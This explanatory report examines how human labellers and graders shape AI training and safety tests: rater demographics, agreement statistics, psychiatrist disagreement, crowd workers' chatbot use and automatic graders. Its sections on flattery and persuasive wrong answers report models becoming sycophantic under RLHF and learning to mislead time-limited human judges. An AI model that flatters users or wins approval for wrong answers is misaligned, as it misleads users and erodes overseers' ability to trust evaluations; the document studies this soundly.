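Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a much broader group for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries described what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

Most participants agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about whether it should reflect their values. The average rating for this was 54, and about a third of people answered below 28 or above 80. The choice of labellers therefore probably matters more for questions of value than for questions of fact. But people who agree that facts are important may still fail to recognise a false statement about drug interactions.

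Participants' stated preferences were only weakly related to how they later rated the models. A developer could therefore end up with a different chatbot by asking people for principles than by asking the same people to compare answers.

PRISM is a limited picture of the world's opinions. All participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards White, Western and educated people. Participants also chose their own topics, so two groups may have given different ratings partly because they asked different questions.

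Two years later, 530 of the participants returned for a second experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each person talked to four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model from Meta. The researchers had trained a second on everyone's PRISM ratings together, and a third to adjust to each person's own ratings as well. The fourth had only a written description of the person.

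People preferred the second and third chatbots to the other two, but liked the third only slightly more than the second. This is evidence against the idea that a model must learn from you in particular to suit you. It doesn't show that 40 contractors would do as well as 1,500 people from around the world, because the researchers didn't train a version on a narrow pool. The judges had also all contributed to the shared training data.

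### Training on different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five answers each to gender-related questions. The answers came from a model without safety training, so some were offensive. Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

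The researchers then trained models on one group's ratings at a time, with the same number of ratings from each group, and repeated the experiment on seven base models. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or White participants' instead of Black participants', raised scores for emotional awareness by almost 5 points.

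These effects are statistically significant but modest. Changes to the procedure had larger effects on toxicity:

| What the researchers changed | Further fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of yes or no | 0.044 |
| Every rating kept, instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Every rating kept, instead of unanimous ones only | 0.203 |

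The last figure is partly due to having less data. People disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the answers, so keeping only unanimous ratings meant discarding most of the data. This is a less likely explanation for the weakness of majority voting, because averaging also reduces several ratings to one and worked almost as well as keeping them all. Majority voting removes the disagreement between raters, as it did with the dog photographs on Mechanical Turk.

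The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret. A program, GPT-4o mini, scored the finished models, and it agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time. If it scores emotional awareness more like White or liberal raters do, models trained on their ratings will score higher for that reason alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a group's preferences carry over into a model, but much weaker evidence that one group's feedback makes a model better. It also used small models and a single topic, and did not measure anything like help with a cyberattack.

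### Flattery

Sometimes almost any group of labellers will reward the wrong thing. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are mistaken. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how feedback can cause it. If labellers tend to choose answers that accept the user's premise, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then makes the model agree more often, even with false premises.

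Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred in Anthropic's published preference data, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Training against the resulting scores sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, cites work by Shapira and Benade showing that whether RLHF makes a model more or less likely to agree with users depends on the bias in the comparisons.

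That bias varies between sets of labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human preferences. The researchers counted how often the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one, and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, where crowd workers imagined they were the user. It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has labellers in five countries.

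Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. Cases in which the user made a false claim about morality or personal relationships are more informative. In those cases, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose labellers slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. Differences between the labellers may not fully explain these results, because the three collections also contain different questions and answers. Isolating the labellers' effect would require showing the same pairs of answers to all three groups.

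Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these collections, so they couldn't measure how much flattery the labels cause. PRISM-X did train models on participants' ratings. The training made the models more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to try to form a relationship with the user, and people preferred them. The experiment took less than an hour on average, so it couldn't measure whether people would still like the flattery a year later.

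Something similar happened in a product with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. In effect, the users had become labellers, without instructions or any check on whether an answer was true.

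Labelling records wouldn't reveal every cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models a short profile of the user just before a question. This raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, without any new labels.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Labellers can also reward a wrong answer because it is convincing. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models were better at persuading the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

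This is a serious problem for any safety claim that relies on approval. A developer could truthfully report that people preferred the new model's medical answers, even though the answers had become no more accurate and their mistakes were harder to spot. Adding more labellers of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would find the same answers convincing. It might help to give labellers more time or access to the correct answer, or to use labellers with relevant expertise. To test for sycophancy, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends asking the same question with the user taking different positions, and measuring the model's agreement with the user separately from its correctness.

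### What a label stands for

Whether the reversal in the painkiller example is a fault depends on why the developer hired labellers. Coyne's three roles for labellers are extension (applying the developer's policy), evidence (judging facts or public opinion) and authority (deciding on behalf of the people affected).

Under extension, if the policy calls for caution, group Y is wrong, and the developer can overrule or replace its members. An outsider would need the instructions, the policy and the rate at which labellers matched the developer's answers. Coyne puts InstructGPT mainly in this category.

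When labels are used as evidence of a fact, such as whether two drugs are safe together, a vote among people who don't know the answer can't establish it. But if researchers want to know what the public finds offensive, a 60–40 split is the finding, and a majority vote would discard it.

If labellers are given the authority to decide, they act as a sort of "mini-legislature", so the proportion of each group among them is part of the decision. An outsider needs to know how the developer chose those proportions and whether it had committed to accepting the result.

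The same agreement rate can therefore mean different things. If labellers are applying a policy or judging a fact, 60 per cent agreement is a warning sign. If they represent a divided public, that rate may accurately reflect the division, and a developer that removed dissenters to raise it would damage its data. A disclosure form with a field for the agreement rate should also have one for the purpose of the labels.

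Developers sometimes mix the roles. In 2022, Anthropic let crowd workers use their own idea of "helpful", which suggests that it treated their judgments as evidence, but its researchers also discussed hard cases with them on Slack. Coyne accepts that this may have been necessary in practice. He is more worried about companies that advertise one role and use another. A developer could say that the public had shaped its chatbot while dropping every labeller who disagreed with its staff, and so appear to share responsibility for any harm with the public. Anyone who read the labellers' instructions and the rules for removing them would be able to see this.

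Publishing individual judgements would help too, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends. HelpSteer2, a public set of preference data, at first included only the average of each answer's scores from different labellers, but the individual scores were added later. If such a release also recorded relevant facts about each labeller, an outsider could give group Y more weight and see which preferences reversed, without paying for new labels.

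### What software has taken over

Developers now have several ways to train a model without asking people to compare its answers. The simplest is to use tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that must pass a test. Another is to replace the labellers with an AI judge. Coyne notes that early studies found this at least as good as human feedback, and much cheaper.

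| Source of the training signal | What software does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Runs the code or compares the result with a known answer | Which problems to set, and what counts as passing |
| Written principles | Applies the principles to each pair of answers | The principles, and whether the AI judge applies them properly |
| Grading criteria | Scores each answer against a list | The list, if experts write it |
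| Human examples | Labels millions of similar pairs | The labels on the examples |

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published unusually good figures for the last method in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They built a set of 26 million preference pairs to train reward models. People and AI judges worked together on the first million or so, and software then selected and labelled the rest without further human help. People therefore checked at most about 4 per cent of the pairs, but their labels guided how the software handled all the others.

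The researchers also tested how much the human work contributed in the first round. Filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar examples that people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points over plain AI labelling. The judges were models from 2025, and a stronger model might need less help.

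A second comparison suggests that working conditions matter at least as much as having a human do the work. People who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they had guidance written for each item, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants under strict rules. This fits what raters have said about vague guidance and short deadlines. It also makes it less clear what counts as human feedback, since the researchers counted a label as human if a person made the final decision, even with a chatbot's help.

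AI judges have preferences of their own, or at least apply those in their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to turn values such as supportiveness into grading criteria. The request didn't mention flattery, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they then trained one small Llama model with an AI judge that used the criteria for that value, and another with a judge that used criteria for its opposite. All 20 values led to more inappropriate agreement than their opposites, with an average of 39.9 per cent for the values and 36.9 per cent for the opposites.

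This effect of three percentage points is about as large as those Ali and colleagues found when they changed the group of labellers, though the two studies measured different things. The researchers also picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 random ones gave mixed results. Even so, a sentence in a list of criteria can change a model without any labeller's involvement. An outsider would learn more about such a system from the criteria than from the labellers' nationalities.

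Software is less convincing as a substitute for particular people. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of the 530 participants, using their profiles. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as the real participants did. But they predicted individual judgements poorly, talked about different subjects and were far more alike than real people. A developer that replaced a varied pool of labellers with them might get the average judgement right but miss the disagreements between people.

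### Where human judgement has moved

Nobody outside the leading developers can say how much of their feedback still comes from people. Neither Anthropic's latest card nor OpenAI's training summary gives the proportion. The jobs that Mercor's workers describe suggest that much of the paid work has shifted from choosing between answers to writing the criteria for a good one.

Like written principles, such criteria give a few individuals more influence. If 40 contractors share the comparisons equally, each supplies 2.5 per cent of them, but a lawyer who writes the criteria for contract questions may affect every answer on the subject. Who wrote and reviewed the criteria therefore matters more than the size of the workforce. A developer can spread the influence by asking a wider group to choose the principles. In collective constitutional AI, which Coyne describes, a representative body picks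 the principles and the AI judge applies them.

People also check the AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used Gemini to grade 41,783 examples from the three preference collections. To test this grading system, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers and five experts labelled another 99. The system agreed with the researchers about 92 per cent of the time and with the experts about 93 per cent. The team therefore relied on 398 human labels to validate tens of thousands of automatic grades.

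## Reliability studies: human judgement inside safety tests

Safety scores depend on people even when software does the marking. Their judgements are part of the measurement, and they can judge the same item inconsistently or make the same mistake every time.

### Where people enter a safety test

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines. Apart from marking the answers, people can affect the result in five ways:

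- They write the questions. If every question is about a common drug, the test can't reveal problems with rare ones.
- They decide what counts as unsafe. An answer that gives the right dose but no warning might pass under one rule and fail under another.
- They act as red-teamers, and what they find depends on their knowledge and the time they have.
- They take the same test as the chatbot, which gives readers a human score for comparison.
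- They check a sample of the marks when a program does the grading.

### Two graders and 1,000 answers

Suppose two people independently mark the same 1,000 answers. Rater A finds 120 unsafe and rater B finds 50, with 40 in common.

| | B: unsafe | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| A: safe | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The raters agree on 910 answers, so their raw agreement is 91 per cent. It is this high mostly because so many of the answers are safe. If B had marked every answer safe without reading any of them, the two would still have agreed 88 per cent of the time.

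Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own totals of safe and unsafe marks but assigned them at random. Both would mark an answer unsafe 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.6 per cent of the time and safe 0.88 × 0.95 = 83.6 per cent of the time, for a total of 84.2 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.842) / (1 − 0.842) = 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

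The developer still has to turn two sets of marks into one score. If one rater marking an answer unsafe is enough, 130 answers count as unsafe, a rate of 13 per cent. If both raters must mark it unsafe, the rate is 4 per cent. A developer with a limit of 5 per cent could pass or fail its own test depending on which rule it chose.

Kappa doesn't show whether A or B is right. A may be noticing dangers that B misses, or objecting to harmless answers. Kappa also tends to be lower when unsafe answers are rare, so kappa values from different tests are hard to compare. The four counts in the middle of the table are more informative than either percentage.

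If raters A and B also mark the developer's previous model, A's strictness will raise both models' unsafe rates. The difference between the two rates may then be more trustworthy than either rate alone, provided the raters differ in the same way on both models.

### Three psychiatrists

Real experts can agree less than A and B do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the raters did not know which model had written each one. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, the severity of potential harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clear the chatbot was about its limitations. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales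 and practising.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor. On a second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, the value for boundaries was −0.203, which means raters agreed less than they would have by chance.

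The psychiatrists disagreed about what a chatbot should say about itself. Rater C wanted an explicit reminder that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers had one, and C gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2. Rater A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 answers that A scored 4 on boundaries, C gave 163 a score of 2.

In interviews, the three also described different priorities. A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. B worried about answers so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again. C looked for cultural context. The paper argues that these are all legitimate clinical views, that more discussion would not reconcile them, and that the average score represents nobody's judgement.

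This is less convincing for boundaries than for empathy. A developer could decide whether the reminder is compulsory, and A and C could apply that rule whatever they thought of it. Their agreement would rise, but it would no longer be evidence of what psychiatrists think is good practice.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide, where a mistake could be fatal, than about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). But the average deviations were small, at 0.60 and 0.46 points on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation also falls when all the answers are of similar quality, because raters have little real difference to detect. The low correlations therefore don't mean that the psychiatrists were far apart on every answer.

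Disagreements between raters make models harder to compare. On boundaries, the raters disagreed more about GPT-5 than about any other model, so a strict rater would not have lowered every model's score by the same amount.

The paper also doesn't make clear whether a high harm score means more danger or less. It describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treats C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger. The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how much psychiatrists disagree in general. The researchers present it only as proof that such disagreement can happen.

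### Experts and the public

Most projects use three to five raters per conversation. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 safety questions, on subjects such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe.

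The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. This is sensible quality control, but it can affect the result, because a rater who sincerely found nothing offensive would look much like one who wasn't reading.

In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 per cent of conversations. In 30 per cent the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and in 4 per cent it was the other way round. The experts' labels therefore give an unsafe rate 26 percentage points higher than the crowd's. The experts aren't a neutral standard, because they also define the guidelines for raters. But a reader who didn't know which group had labelled the conversations could badly misjudge the chatbot.

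### Why labellers disagree

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a study from Apple, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement. Labellers may misunderstand the task, the rules may be vague, or people may hold different values. A majority vote handles all three in the same way, but better training addresses the first, clearer wording addresses the second, and the third requires a decision about whose values should count.

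Asking labellers to explain every choice is expensive, and people often can't explain their decisions accurately. The researchers instead inferred each labeller's personal rules from the labels. Software first recorded which concepts, such as weapons or a refusal by the chatbot, appeared in each text. A simple statistical model then learned which concepts led a particular labeller to mark a text unsafe.

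To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o play "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The method identified this difference from their labels alone. It also predicted 71 to 83 per cent of the labels that five ordinary AI models gave, which is good for such simple rules but leaves a fair amount unexplained.

The researchers then applied it to DICES. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The guidelines didn't clearly settle either case. Judgements also differed between groups of raters. When a user claimed the Earth was flat, one chatbot spoke kindly about the wonders of nature and asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennials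 tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

These explanations cover only part of the disagreement. The method looks for reasons to mark a text unsafe, so it can show why raters flagged conversations that the experts had passed. But in most cases where the experts and the crowd's majority differed, the experts had flagged a conversation that the majority had passed. Oesterling and colleagues also count all 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom the DICES team had removed, so some of the misunderstandings may come from raters who weren't trying.

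### Agreement and accuracy

Graders who share a gap in their knowledge can agree perfectly while approving dangerous answers. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotation teams too often treat agreement as proof of quality. They base this on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on such teams. They want teams to examine reliability (whether repeating the annotation would give the same result) separately from validity (whether the result is correct).

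They also identify five sources of trouble, which call for different remedies. In the medicines test, they might look like this:

| Source | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired grader clicks the wrong button | A second grader |
| Ambiguity | The rules don't cover missing warnings | Rewrite the rules and mark again |
| Impossibility | Safety depends on the patient's kidneys, which the question doesn't mention | Add the information or drop the question |
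| Subjectivity | Graders differ on how much risk an adult may choose to take | Report the split |
| Annotator identity | A grader with kidney disease notices a danger that others miss | Recruit graders with relevant experience |

Hiring more graders of the same kind would help mainly with the first.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) is more critical of agreement as a goal. It reviews 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and argues that the field wrongly treats disagreement as noise. Workers who fear losing pay, for example, may give the answer they think the requester wants. The paper also warns about systems in which software proposes a label and a person confirms it, because people tend to accept plausible suggestions. A developer that checked its automatic grader this way would probably overestimate the grader's accuracy. Hiding the software's verdict until the person has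 decided would avoid the problem.

Munir and colleagues are right that disagreement can be informative. The psychiatrists' split over boundaries shows where a developer needs to make a decision. But DICES also contained careless raters and people who had misread the task, and we learn little about safety from their dissent. So besides keeping every vote, somebody has to find out why people differed.

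### Graders who ask a chatbot

A person's grade is not an independent check if a chatbot supplied it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarising task. Chatbots are good at summarising, so the figure is not a good guide to other work.

Researchers who pay crowd workers for written answers still find it hard to know whether a person wrote them. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of these 100 had noticed AI-generated answers in their data. Almost two-thirds of the 44 had treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI use, and six had kept the suspect answers without treating them differently.

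Completion speed may be a poor clue to whether a survey participant used a chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey in summer 2025 and recorded copying and pasting. The people they suspected of using chatbots took longer than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Xu and Malkin suspected 84 per cent of 49 participants on Mechanical Turk, but about 41 per cent of the participants there had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate organised fraud more than the habits of ordinary workers. On Prolific, a platform popular with academics, they suspected only five of 150 people across three versions of the survey.

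The newest and most direct estimate comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Sixty-eight per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but only 1 per cent of submissions showed any sign of ChatGPT use, and the rate had not detectably risen. Researchers almost always paid for the submissions that showed such signs, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

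The true rate could be higher, since three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. The study covers one well-regarded platform and no outsourcing firms, but it is still good evidence that chatbots have not yet replaced most human judgement in online research.

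The average may not reassure a reader of a safety test, though, because 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. If one of them were among a test's five graders, a chatbot could have influenced up to a fifth of the marks. About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which is how safety grades are usually given. Prolific's detector screens only free text, so it does not check these answers. A developer can address this by using known graders and recording which tools they had. Some graders may also have been told to use a chatbot, as one of Gemini's raters alleged.

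### Checks on automatic graders

Automatic graders need far fewer people, but when a test calls for judgement, someone has to establish how good the program's judgement is.

Clear rules can make judgements much more consistent. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), native speakers and the automatic grader used the same written policy to mark answers in Indian languages. On whether an answer was safe or unsafe, kappa between the people and the program was 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi, about twice the figure for raters A and B. People and software can therefore apply a policy in much the same way, but the policy itself could still be wrong.

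Human and automated graders can agree much less on difficult cases. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person marked 618 responses to attacks on protected models without seeing the automated grader's verdicts. On the 341 responses where the grader gave conflicting verdicts across five attempts, it agreed with the person no more often than chance (a kappa of 0.01). On 80 responses where its verdicts were unanimous, they agreed 79 per cent of the time. Overall, the person counted 494 successful attacks and the grader counted 402, so the automated grading made the safeguards look stronger.

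*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found an error in the opposite direction. It compared automatic graders with 6,442 human-verified labels. In tests involving deliberate attacks, the graders did only slightly better than chance on average and overstated how often attacks worked. An attacker's odd wording can fool the grader as well as the model, so the test records a success even though the model has revealed nothing dangerous.

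Readers therefore can't apply a standard correction to automatic scores. They need the results of a check on the same kind of material, with missed dangers and false alarms counted separately, and they need to know how the developer chose the sample. The 618 responses were mostly the hardest ones, so error rates measured on them would overstate how often the grader errs on an ordinary test. Only one person marked them, so some of the grader's apparent errors may have been that person's.

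Using several AI models doesn't remove the problem. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label texts about drugs and weapons, each pair disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of the texts.

### Red-teaming as work

In red-teaming, testers influence the result through the attacks they think of trying. A tester who knows the coded language of white supremacists can try attacks that other testers might not think of. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal for a research workshop, notes that red-teamers' identities and organisations may affect AI systems in subtle ways, and gives crowd workers used by Anthropic as an example of who does this work.

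Red-teaming can be distressing. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call it "interactional labor". A content moderator looks at material that already exists, whereas a red-teamer plays a malicious person, coaxes harmful text out of the model, writes a report on it and starts again. Some red-teamers have described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Many red-teamers are not permanent employees, which can make mental health care harder to get, and confidentiality rules can prevent them from talking about what they have seen.

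It is unclear how common these problems are. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on the psychological effects, and Pendse and colleagues rely heavily on comparisons with other jobs, including acting and conflict photography. They also acknowledge that participants in an Anthropic study felt positive about the work.

The distress could affect test results as well as testers. Someone who slept badly after a day of playing a child abuser might choose another subject the next morning. The final report would then contain fewer findings about child abuse, and a reader might conclude that the model handled the subject well. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. Developers could show how much testing each topic received by publishing the hours spent and the number of attempts. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether a report of "no serious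 failures" followed a thorough search or a brief one.

### Human comparison groups

A model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge means little unless readers know how well people do on the same test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of AI benchmark papers, found that 146 papers compared models with people and 305 did not.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows how much comparing a model with human experts can matter. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than they were. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, which is a much more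 serious finding.

Their comparison had a flaw, which they pointed out. On one test, about problems in virology laboratories, Gemini had to choose a single correct answer, while the experts had to identify all the correct answers. This difference in format can affect scores considerably. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on the easier, single-answer version, so o3 seemed no better. When they had to identify all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

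Comparisons with humans also depend on who the people were and how hard they tried. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a model looks more alarming against a weak comparison group than against a strong one. "Better than the average person" could mean better than a virologist with a day to think, or better than a crowd worker who was hurrying or had asked a chatbot.

### What to publish with a safety score

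Developers already have a checklist for much of this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up in consultation with 23 experts. If people did the grading, a report should describe who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If a program did it, the report should identify the underlying model and state whether anyone compared its marks with a person's or another program's. The standard also covers how a developer recruited its human comparison group. Developers can withhold dangerous details if an independent body sees them and vouches for them in the report.

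The checklist does not ask whether the graders had also helped to train the model, and it doesn't cover red-teaming. With those added, the facts a reader needs depend on how the developer produced the score:

| Source of the score | What a reader needs |
|---|---|
| People marked answers | Their number, relevant expertise and languages; the rules; whether they had trained the model or could use AI; how many marked each answer; the counts of agreement and disagreement by topic; how the developer combined the marks |
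| A program marked answers | The program and its instructions; the size and choice of the human-checked sample; missed dangers and false alarms |
| Red-teamers attacked the model | Their expertise; hours and attempts per topic; what counted as a success; any pay or time limits that affected what they tried |
| The developer compared the model with people | Who they were; their time, tools and incentives; whether they took the same version of the test |

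In the earlier example, a developer could write: "Two pharmacists who had not helped train the model marked 1,000 answers in English. Both marked 40 unsafe, one marked a further 80, and the other a further 10. We counted only the 40, which gives a rate of 4 per cent." A reader could then work out the kappa and the rate of 13 per cent that comes from counting every answer either pharmacist marked unsafe, and would know to ask about the 90 answers on which they disagreed.
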